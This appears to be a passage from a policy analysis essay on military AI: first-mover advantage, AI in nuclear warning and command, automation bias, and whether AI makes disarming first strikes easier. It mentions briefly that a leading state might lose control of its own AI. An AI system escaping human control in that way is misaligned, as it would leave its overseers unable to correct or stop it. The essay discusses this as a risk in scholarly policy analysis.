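According to an article in The Washington Post, a stolen design is of little use to a state without an advanced industrial and scientific base of its own. The same writers added in War on the Rocks that very small imperfections can make an aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. Manufacturers remove those flaws through years of testing, and a thief who has only the drawings has to repeat much of that work.

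If Gilli and Gilli are right, the advantage of fielding a complex weapon first may be growing, as The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) inferred. But two cases are weak evidence for such a general claim. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objected that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states legally acquire advanced weapons and often the technology to make them. China's nuclear submarines are a counter-example that bears on the nuclear balance. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* reports that China made them quieter in roughly half the time that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed, and considers espionage a possible explanation.

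### Battleships, atomic bombs and aircraft carriers

When Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning battleships armed only with heavy guns. An Italian engineer had publicised the concept in 1903, so the idea was hardly secret. *Dreadnought* could fire eight heavy guns to one side where its contemporaries could fire four, and its turbines let it steam continuously at almost 21 knots. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Royal Navy commissioned it in December 1906 and the first American equivalents were complete in early 1910, so Britain led the United States by a little more than three years. Germany put its first two ships of this type into its 1906 programme, a year after Britain's, according to a table in Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*.

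*Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, including those of Britain, which had the most. Britain would have lost that advantage anyway once another navy carried out its plans for a similar ship, which weakens the criticism that Admiral Fisher, who led the design, threw it away. When war broke out in 1914, Britain still had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, mostly because it could keep building ships rather than because of its three-year head start.

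The atomic bomb offered much better conditions for a lasting lead. It was very expensive, no commercial market spread the technology, and the Manhattan Project worked in isolation. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test, which espionage had helped, in August 1949. Using the bomb first had a great effect because Japan had no defence against it. Japan surrendered within days, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed to that decision.

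The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons for four years, but the monopoly did not let it win outright, because it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. The United States never went to war over the Soviet programme, and a more ruthless government might have. This objection has some force, but it means that a decisive lead is useful only to a government willing to exploit it before it ends.

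The Americans also had trouble recognising that their lead was over. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the Soviet test, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, but some senior officials refused to believe the evidence until they saw further intelligence.

Britain gained little from inventing the aircraft carrier, while the American and Japanese navies gained a lasting advantage by being the first to use it well. According to Horowitz's 2018 article, the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly for aircraft that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Their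 lead proved very durable, and other countries could not close it quickly by spending money or following visible examples. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed, and China, after two decades of work, was only beginning to become competent when Horowitz wrote.

### Machine learning is quick to copy and slow to adopt

The core of a machine-learning system is a trained model, and models spread quickly. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. According to a second article from the Modern War Institute, these open-weight models now lag the best models by three months, and comparable abilities are available on consumer hardware within twelve months. By the article's estimate, algorithms also become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a state using methods three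 months old would need only about 1.3 times (the fourth root of 3) as much computing power as the leader to get the same performance.

Espionage could shorten the lag further. Stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips, whereas a thief with the plans for a stealth fighter still has to build one. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies poorly to the model itself, but much better to a system that connects the model to satellites, aircraft and commanders, where small faults can still undermine the whole.

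The three-month figure also describes general ability, and armed forces may need more specialised systems. Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that software for managing a battle has no obvious civilian counterpart, and that even ordinary image recognition needs extra protection against jamming, hacking and deception before soldiers can rely on it. He left open whether the most important military AI would come from commercial research and spread rapidly, or from defence research and stay with a few leading powers for longer.

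Adoption takes more time in either case. Armed forces have to collect data on the objects they want to recognise, connect sensors and weapons through networks that work under attack, test the system, and then rewrite doctrine and retrain people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that entrenched culture, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a weakened industrial base obstruct this work in the United States. It expects most of these barriers to fall in a total war with an equal opponent, but not in peacetime or a limited war.

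A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* concluded that American companies might make the breakthroughs first while China adopts them faster. China would need to be only slightly faster to overtake the United States. If China takes three months to copy a system and American forces take five years to adopt it, China would field it first by adopting it in four years and eight months.

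This is also the best argument for starting early. A force that has worked with AI for several years has data, trained staff and tested procedures that others cannot get by copying software. Horowitz's 2026 article gives an example of excessive caution from the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result.

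But starting early is different from relying on a system early. Horowitz describes a common cycle in which people first expect more of a technology than it can deliver, then trust it too little, and judge it about right only with experience. Forces that field AI during the first stage may trust it when they should not. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews had false confidence in their system's ability to tell friend from foe, which led to friendly fire.

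Using AI first in an attack can also bring a real but short-lived advantage, most clearly in cyber operations. In ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US navy secretary calls the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable". A state whose software finds an unknown flaw can exploit it against others and repair it in its own systems. Once its rivals have similar tools, they can find and repair the flaw too.

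### The case for a decisive lead

Everything so far assumes that AI improves at a fairly steady pace, but the argument for a decisive lead does not. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The argument is that AI capable of AI research helps to build better AI, which does the research even faster, so a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and describe this as arguably an early stage of the process.

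A simple growth model makes the argument precise. If a system's ability grows at a rate proportional to its present level, growth is exponential, and a rival following the same path three months later always has the same fraction of the leader's ability. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of the present level, ability at date *t* is *K*/(*T* − *t*), where *K* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. The ratio of the leader's ability to that of a rival three months behind is then 1 + 3/(*T* − *t*), with time in months.

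| Months left until *T* | Leader's ability divided by the rival's |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 13 |

A three-month lead makes almost no difference at the start of this process but a great deal by the end. No real process goes to infinity, though. At some point a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow the leader down, and a rival on the same path would reach that point three months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those three months to stop the rival.

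It is uncertain whether AI research will accelerate like this. Nobody has observed such an acceleration, so experts can only offer opinions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Even with such an acceleration, a state would gain a decisive military advantage only under two conditions, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The gain in military ability must be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one with projects of their own. It must also be large enough to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, which is a separate and disputed question. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals who see the gain coming can interfere, by coercion or attack, before the leader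 achieves it. They assume the two conditions for the sake of argument, not as a prediction, and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

Production is another obstacle. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, manufacture and military practice. Suppose a leader three months ahead in software needs two years to build the sensors and missiles that its AI has designed. For the last 21 of those months, its rival's software is as good as the leader's was at the start. The objection would be much weaker if AI also accelerated manufacturing, or if the decisive weapon were itself software.

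Rendall and colleagues also mention the view that spies could make any lead short-lived, and they warn that the leading state might lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have won. The Modern War Institute's essay on superintelligence expects nothing comparable to the radioactive samples of 1949, so both sides may be unsure who has crossed the threshold, or when. Horowitz thought in 2018 that no country was likely to get far enough ahead to lock in its lead. He wrote before coding agents made the acceleration argument more plausible, but production problems and interference by rivals remain obstacles. A decisive lead is possible, but only if several uncertain conditions all favour the leader.

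### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 fails if the gain is supposed to come from inventing a technology first. The British navy gained little from inventing the aircraft carrier, and a trained model is easier to copy than a ship.

The advantage of fielding a system first can last for years if the system is complex, specifically military and hard to fit into an existing organisation. This supports the argument about haste less than one might expect, because most of a durable lead comes from data, integration, testing and trained people. A state that fields AI before it is ready skips some of that work, so its early gain is mainly the model, which rivals can copy in months.

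The first state to use military AI in combat may gain a large but brief advantage, and only if there is a war. A government that expects to fight soon therefore has a reason to field its system early. Otherwise, it has a reason to keep the system secret and continue testing it.

A delay of a few months would do permanent harm only if a country could win the contest in AI development outright. The United States and China lead that contest, so the prospect of winning it cannot explain why India or Pakistan would hurry, unless they fear what the two leading countries might do with their advantage. That prospect is also mainly a reason to spend on research and data centres. Rushing half-tested targeting software to the armed forces would do little to help a country win.

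That leaves the weaker version of the premise, which requires only that governments believe in a lasting gain. Many leaders talk as if they do. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and China's national strategy of the same year aimed to build a "first mover advantage". President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins. Governments cannot count a rival's algorithms the way they count ships, so such beliefs are hard to correct, and Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst. He also thinks the pressure exists however fast the technology spreads, because states will either fear a lead they cannot copy or feel they must race to keep up. But a state that can copy an advance within months has less reason to race, since it loses only months by waiting for test results. The leaders' statements are good evidence that they want to be ahead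 in AI, but much weaker evidence that any of them would accept an untested system to get there.

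## Why a state unsure of its nuclear deterrent might adopt AI early

A government can want to lead in AI and still refuse to field a system that fails its tests. Premise 3 is that a state less sure of its deterrent is less likely to refuse. The fullest argument for such a link is in Horowitz's 2026 article. Horowitz expects states that are more confident in their second-strike capability to be less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces.

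### Trading reliability for speed

A vulnerable state might badly want AI in its nuclear force because software may detect a missile launch faster than people can, and uncrewed vehicles can stay at sea or in the air for longer than crewed ones. The drawback is reduced reliability. Developers have to train warning software on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large record of real ones, and the software may make unpredictable errors when reality differs from the simulation. An opponent may also hack it or feed it false data.

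A state that thinks enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can do without the extra speed of AI, because its leaders can wait to find out whether an alarm is real and still retaliate. A state that could lose its weapons or its leaders in the first half-hour of an attack has more to gain from that speed, and so has more reason to tolerate the software's errors.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a state thinks that a rival will attack in a crisis with probability *a*, and that such an attack would leave it unable to retaliate with probability *v*. AI would remove a share *r* of that second risk but add a probability *e* that the state launches by mistake. If both disasters are equally bad, the state gains from AI as long as

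*e* < *a* × *v* × *r*

Suppose *a* is 1 per cent and *r* is one half. A secure state, with *v* at 5 per cent, should accept AI only if it would cause a mistaken launch in fewer than 1 crisis in 4,000. An insecure state, with *v* at 50 per cent, can accept up to 1 in 400. The gap widens if weakness also makes an attack more likely. If rivals were a tenth as likely to attack the secure state as the insecure one, the secure state's limit would fall to 1 in 40,000. But even 1 in 400 is a demanding standard for software that nobody has used during a real attack, so an insecure state still has good reason to test carefully.

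Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, and Horowitz thinks one reason may be their confidence in the existing forces. He suggests that North Korea "or even Pakistan" might find automation more tempting because they see themselves as highly vulnerable. He connects Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers with its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's. That belief could make Russia turn to nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

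Russia is a poor example for the argument. A state that expects to lose a conventional war may depend more on its nuclear weapons without doubting that they would survive, and Russia has the largest stockpile in the world. Horowitz names no AI programme in North Korea or Pakistan. He admits that the evidence on AI in nuclear systems is "nascent" at best, and he expects the coming years to show whether his argument is right.

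### More rivals, more weapons or more software

If a second rival is as likely to attack as the first, *a* doubles, and so does the error rate the state can accept. But the warning software now has to monitor two countries and has perhaps twice as many chances to raise a false alarm, so *e* may double too. The remaining effect is on *v*, because the state needs surviving weapons for each rival.

A state can also lower *v* by building more warheads, mobile launchers or submarines, without adding a system that could mistake sunlight for a missile. Horowitz suggests in a footnote that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles might make dangerous uses of AI less necessary.

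Chinese and American writers have proposed hardware as the response even when the threat was AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which said that American AI was adding to Chinese and Russian fears for their mobile missile launchers. The report warned that the resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI, which is close to premise 3, but it also said a country could preserve its deterrent by strengthening its silos against attack. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, considered the danger that AI and better sensors might expose American submarines while the country faced two large rivals. It suggested exploring road-mobile missiles.

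Whether AI can replace such weapons depends on what the state is afraid of.

| The state fears that | More or better-hidden weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| an attack would destroy its weapons | address the problem directly | supplements them, for example by keeping uncrewed vehicles hidden for longer |
| it would learn of an attack too late to launch | remove the need to launch quickly | can partly replace them by speeding up the warning |
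| an attack would kill its leaders or cut their communications | do almost nothing | could pass on or trigger the order to retaliate |

The time software saves matters most when missiles travel a short distance. Suppose a state needs 5 minutes to confirm an enemy launch and 10 to carry out an order. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the leader has 15 minutes to decide, and software that halves the confirmation time adds another 2.5. If the missile takes 16 minutes, the same software extends the decision time from 1 minute to 3.5. SIPRI gives India and Pakistan as an example of neighbours whose closeness leaves little time to decide.

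But most of the smaller nuclear states could not make full use of those minutes, because they deploy few or no warheads. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles cannot launch on warning, even if its software confirms an attack quickly, but it could use the time to disperse its launchers or move its leaders.

Larger forces can also use AI as a supplement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's possible benefits. Software that provides a second check on satellite and radar data is much less risky than software on which the whole warning depends. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, names the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure as one of three factors that determine the risk, along with the role of humans and whether AI favours attack or defence.

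A state with a small arsenal and one strong rival can be under more pressure to automate than a state with a large arsenal and two. If North Korea kept adding warheads at its latest annual rate, it would need four more years to reach 100. The United States has 1,930 undeployed warheads in its stockpile and could load some of them onto existing missiles. Software should therefore appeal more to North Korea, even though the United States has two large rivals. North Korea would still need satellites or radars to supply warning software with data, and these are slow and expensive to build. Automating the order to retaliate might be easier, because it could require only sensors on North Korea's own territory and a way to check whether its leaders were alive.

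### Perimeter and Poseidon

The Soviet Union developed a system of this kind, called Perimeter, during the Cold War. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike the United States. A person had to activate the American system for sending launch orders, but it then also delivered them automatically.

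Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes a system that can launch long-range missiles automatically, which would leave local commanders no part in the decision to launch. In it, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, says he believes the system is operational. Work may be well informed, but his belief is not documented evidence.

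The Soviet Perimeter system long predates modern machine learning, but it shows why a state might automate. The Soviet Union planned mainly against one rival and had an enormous arsenal, yet it still had a motive to automate, because extra warheads are useless if nobody is left to order their use. Perimeter may also have had a calming effect, since a leader who trusts that retaliation is automatic has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed alarm.

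Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, is more relevant to the present debate. President Putin described it in 2018, and in theory it could wait for years near an enemy coast. Horowitz says it is disputed whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. SIPRI says it will reportedly operate autonomously, but does not specify what it would do on its own. A torpedo that steers itself is much less dangerous than one that chooses when to attack. The United States, by contrast, decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber, and the general then in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop".

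### What is known about AI in nuclear forces

Recent overviews disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command and control. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any state planned to use AI there directly, but called its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain" and thought it likely to enter nuclear command itself within a decade. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported on a workshop whose participants broadly agreed that AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI and what counts as nuclear command, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems.

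The newer sources are inconclusive. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces were racing to integrate AI into nuclear command, but he named no system. According to The News (2026), SIPRI's latest yearbook describes a more modest role for AI, in support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

The table separates the firmer evidence from reports and inferences. Most of the entries on the United States, China and India come from Saalman's survey, and the Russian statements come from Zatsepina.

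| State | Firmer evidence | Reports and inferences |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The head of Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that it would use machine learning to speed up human decisions. A 2023 strategy covers AI in warhead design, production and maintenance. | AI may already assist early warning and signals processing. |
| China | A state-owned missile company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. | An air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles. Nuclear-capable bombers may have AI decision aids. |
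| Russia | Defence ministry experts called in 2021 for AI analysis to support decisions on nuclear forces. | Perimeter may still be operational, and Poseidon may operate autonomously. |
| India | A long official report on military AI in 2022 did not contain the word "nuclear". | AI may have a role in producing nuclear-capable missiles and in managing naval vessels. |
| Pakistan and North Korea | Horowitz names no programme. | Both may find automation tempting. |

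Saalman found far more official material for the United States than for China or India, which explains much of the difference between the rows. Indian officials refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her and may have projects that they did not disclose, so the thin Indian record is only weak evidence of restraint. But India best fits premise 1, and the uses of AI that Saalman found there are mostly in factories, ships and conventional weapons, and none puts an untested system in charge of nuclear warning.

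The United States has the most secure nuclear weapons and the most documented uses of AI, but this contradicts Horowitz only if every use counts equally. His argument is about dangerous uses, and software that schedules a bomber's repairs is much less dangerous than software that interprets a missile alarm. Among the largest powers, the wish to get ahead may also explain AI adoption better than insecurity does. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, thought the United States, Russia and China were likely to explore nuclear uses of AI as each looked for areas of advantage.

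A second rival affects American planning for nuclear command. FAS (2026) lists China's rise and Russian weapons among the issues facing the system's modernisation. These are reasons to replace old equipment, but they do not require the replacement to rely on AI, still less on untested AI.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

The risk also depends on how well people understand a system when they adopt it. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people are overconfident in a technology at first, then come to distrust it, often after accidents and even while it is improving. Finally, their beliefs about the technology match its performance, which he calls calibration.

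Horowitz considers overconfidence the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability because of automation bias. He cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Those with it missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, entirely correct indicators.

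Overconfidence in a warning system is especially harmful with nuclear warnings because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, never misses an attack, and wrongly raises an alarm for 1 harmless event in 10,000. It will produce about one false alarm a year. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. An overconfident officer may read the system's 99.99 per cent accuracy as a 99.99 per cent chance of attack. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz write that the 1983 false alarm reached the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov at the system's highest confidence level.

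Overconfidence in a new system can lead an insecure state to adopt it when a secure state would not. Suppose the system would cause a mistaken launch in 1 crisis in 100, but its overconfident owners estimate 1 in 1,000. The insecure state described earlier, with a limit of 1 in 400, would mistakenly adopt it, while the secure state, with a limit of 1 in 4,000, would reject it even on the optimistic estimate.

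Distrust is also risky, because officers may ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. But when they ignore it, they fall back on methods they already know, and Horowitz thinks slight distrust of a good warning system could be a useful safeguard.

Not every technology goes through these stages. Horowitz gives the example of DVD players, whose reputation improved steadily along with their performance. He also thinks training can reduce overconfidence from the start, because his research with Lauren Kahn found that overconfidence was associated with low levels of knowledge and experience of AI. But officers may never fully learn how much to trust nuclear warning software. They can learn from false alarms, but they get no practice with real attacks, so they cannot find out how often the software would miss one.

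### Autocrats and unreliable soldiers

Horowitz expects autocracies to accept more of these risks. Autocrats distrust their populations and often their armed forces, and some promote officers for loyalty instead of ability to prevent coups. AI would let a small group of loyalists control larger forces from a central post. An autocrat may also fear that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime would disobey a nuclear launch order. Passing the order through fewer people reduces that danger.

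The same wish for central control can make an autocrat reluctant to hand power to machines, as Horowitz concedes. Many autocrats also protect themselves by keeping several armed organisations that can check one another, and centralised AI would undermine that arrangement. He thinks Leninist regimes such as China's tend not to do this, and so might be more inclined to centralise. Perimeter fits his argument poorly, because by most accounts it would have given launch authority to more people. A state's political system can also affect its use of AI separately from the number of rivals it has. If Russia, China or North Korea takes unusual risks with AI, the reason could be that its leaders fear their own soldiers.

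### Would armed forces accept weapons that might fail?

Horowitz objects to the more alarming forecasts about AI because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control them. Modern armed forces test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike commitments that would prevent them from making decisions about escalation themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* concludes that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future.

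Leaders' wish to keep control is a strong reason to keep AI out of launch decisions but a much weaker reason to keep it out of warning and advice, because a leader who receives an AI assessment remains formally in control. The Russian experts whom Zatsepina quotes wanted AI to analyse the military situation while officials made the final decision. Automation bias could then weaken the officials' control without anyone having decided to give it up.

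A state may want weapons that work and still fail to test them adequately. Soviet authorities rushed flawed warning satellites into service before the 1983 false alarm, although the consequences of a failure were obvious.

Some leaders might want to give up control even over launch decisions. War on the Rocks explains that a leader who delegates the launch to a computer can threaten more credibly, because backing down becomes harder. A leader who expects to die in the first strike would lose control at that point anyway. This reasoning also appeals to some people in the United States, which has a large arsenal. Kritik Bakış reports that two American authors have called for the country to build its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate if the country's leaders were gone.

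### Which insecure states premise 3 describes

Insecurity makes AI more attractive to a state only under three conditions. The state must fear that an attack would kill its leaders or come with too little warning, because AI can do little for weapons that are too few or too exposed. It must have no hardware solution it could deploy quickly. It must also either overestimate the software or consider the danger great enough to knowingly accept its errors. Pakistan and North Korea may meet these conditions, but each plans mainly against one nuclear-armed state rather than several.

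The premise also holds only if a state would accept less testing, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of states' interest in AI. The Soviet satellites are the closest documented case, but they contained no machine learning, and the Soviet Union may have hurried for reasons other than doubt about its deterrent.

China is the most useful case to watch. It has two nuclear rivals, has begun research on AI for radar and missile tracking, and appears to be moving towards launch on warning, which would make the speed of its software matter much more. If China came to depend on such software before testing it thoroughly, that would be the first modern example of premise 3. But the United States is probably the main cause of China's doubts about its deterrent, so the example would still be weak evidence that China adopted the software early because it had several rivals.

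## Whether AI increases the temptation to strike first

China doubts its deterrent mainly because it fears that an American attack could destroy most of its nuclear weapons. AI could deepen that fear by helping an attacker find them. This fear concerns the advantage of striking first, whereas the five premises concern fielding AI before rivals do. The two are connected because a state that becomes easier for a rival to disarm grows less sure of its deterrent and may hurry to adopt AI itself.

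### When striking first looks better than waiting

Consider a government in a crisis that can either attack now or wait. Let *P* be the value of waiting if no attack comes, and *S* the value of waiting if the rival strikes. Let *F* be the value of striking first, including the damage from any retaliation. If the government puts the chance of an attack at *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*P* + *qS* on average. Striking is better when *F* is larger than this, which happens when

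*q* > (*P* − *F*)/(*P* − *S*)

Suppose *P* is 0, *S* is −100 and *F* is −60. The threshold is then 60 per cent, so a government that thinks an attack 40 per cent likely should wait. If *F* improves to −30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent and the same government should strike. It expects a disaster either way and strikes only because it expects waiting to be worse.

Improving *S* has the opposite effect. If *F* is −60, reducing the harm of being struck from −100 to −80 raises a state's threshold from 60 to 75 per cent. AI that protects a state's own forces, for instance by keeping uncrewed vehicles on patrol for longer, can therefore make a crisis safer.

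Each government's estimate of *q* also depends on what it thinks the other will do. Suppose both have the same threshold and neither knows how likely the other thinks an attack is, so each treats every figure from 0 to 100 per cent as equally probable. If the threshold is 60 per cent, each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other is frightened enough to strike, which is below the threshold, so both wait. If the threshold is 30 per cent, each sees a 70 per cent chance, so both strike. They switch from waiting to striking when the threshold falls past 50 per cent. Real governments know more about each other, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in *F* can lower the threshold enough to turn a stand-off into a war that neither side wanted.

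### The case that AI makes disarming strikes easier

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, made the best-known argument that first strikes are becoming more effective. States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. In 2017, Lieber and Press argued that more accurate missiles were overcoming hardening and better sensors were overcoming concealment, creating a new era of counterforce, or attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons. Machine learning has an obvious use in searching satellite images for mobile launchers, though their argument did not depend on it.

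*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, extends this argument to the 2030s. Pimpale argues that the necessary satellites, sensors and interceptors use known technology but are too expensive or slow to deploy at the required scale. AI could make them affordable by automating much of the research, design and production. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this, and estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The analysis is qualitative, partly because much of the necessary information is secret, and it assumes that one of the two countries will be far ahead.

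Missile defence is central to the scheme, because an attacker can tolerate a few surviving missiles if it can shoot them down. A defence that would stop only a small share of a full attack can still be valuable against the few missiles left after a first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Fired at 200 missiles, they would stop about 24. If a US first strike had left only 10 missiles with one warhead each, the United States could fire four interceptors at each missile, with about a two-in-three chance of stopping them all.

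This calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that the missiles carry no decoys. If each missile carried four decoys that the defence could not distinguish from the warhead, 44 interceptors would face 50 objects, and about five of the ten warheads would get through. The blog proposes a far larger defence, with thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space.

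AI might also make an attack more acceptable to the leaders ordering it. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, and pimpale thinks this might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders who care about those deaths would then value *F* more highly, even if the strike destroyed no more weapons.

### Hiding, moving and deceiving

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence of disarming a state with well-protected nuclear forces. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. He uses "AGI" broadly, so his argument covers present-day machine learning as well as hypothetical superintelligence.

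An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go well, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. Better AI would improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether their forecasts had become more accurate or merely more persuasive. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for such an attack may be computationally intractable, in which case even much better software would not make the attack workable.

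The defender can make the attacker's task even harder with decoys. Suppose it has 200 launchers and adds 800 decoys that the attacker cannot tell apart from them. The attacker then needs 1,000 warheads instead of 200 to hit every possible target once. It would need 2,000 to fire two at each, which is more than the United States or Russia has deployed.

Random choices also limit prediction. Fearon's examples are a general who picks an attack route by tossing a coin and missiles that change course unpredictably, and the same reasoning applies to a truck carrying a missile. If the crew decides at random which way to turn, AI cannot predict the turn from past patterns, although a satellite might still detect it.

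The delay between finding a launcher and hitting it also helps its crew. Suppose the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the attacker loses sight of it after one satellite image. The table shows how large an area the launcher could be in when the warhead arrives.

| Flight time of the attacking missile | 10 minutes to analyse the image and give the order | 1 minute |
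|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,230 km² | 1,340 km² |
| 10 minutes | 560 km² | 170 km² |

If one warhead can destroy a launcher within 3 kilometres, it covers about 28 square kilometres. The attacker would need about 80 warheads for the largest area and 6 for the smallest. Faster analysis alone would cut the 80 to only 47, because most of the delay is flight time. AI helps much more when the attacking missiles start close to their targets. It could help most if the attacker could keep the launcher in view and send the missile a new position during flight, or if the missile could search for the launcher on its own. Tunnels and decoys would then protect the launcher better than speed.

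Fearon expects states that feel exposed to find other ways to retaliate. Submarines could operate in large inland lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships. States could smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's territory in advance or place them on the seabed. A cyberattack would disable command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Thoroughly separating nuclear systems from outside networks would make even the cyberattack difficult.

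Some of these measures would preserve the ability to retaliate but create new dangers, as Fearon acknowledges. A bomb hidden in a foreign city is harder for its owner to guard than a missile in a silo. A rival that discovered one during a crisis would have good reason to think an attack had begun.

Fearon and pimpale disagree mainly about speed. Fearon thinks countermeasures can restore deterrence, although he accepts that the time needed to build them could matter. pimpale replies that a state with better AI could develop answers to each countermeasure faster than its rival could develop new ones, but concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly and that faster research eventually has to wait for experiments. The defender has an advantage because it needs only a few weapons that the attacker fails to find, while the attacker needs satellites, missiles and interceptors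 that all work together. The exception is a defender that does not know how far behind it is.

### How many weapons would survive

Small failure rates matter a great deal when an attack has many targets. If an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, 10 survive on average. At 99 per cent, an average of 2 survive, but the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent (0.99 to the power of 200). The last column of the table shows the result for a much smaller force.

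| Success rate for each target | Average survivors out of 200 | Chance of destroying all 200 | Chance of destroying all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |

If the attacker fired two warheads at each target, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying any one target would be 99.75 per cent and the chance of destroying all 200 would rise to 61 per cent. But a second warhead helps only if the first malfunctions or misses, not if the attacker has the wrong location for a submarine, because then both warheads go to the wrong place.

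Failures may also share a cause. In the extreme case, a 95 per cent success rate could mean a 95 per cent chance that the whole attack works and a 5 per cent chance that a software fault makes it fail everywhere. The average number of survivors would still be 10, but the attacker would face a small risk of full retaliation instead of near-certain retaliation by a few weapons. Since nobody can run a full test, the attacker could not know whether failures would be independent or shared.

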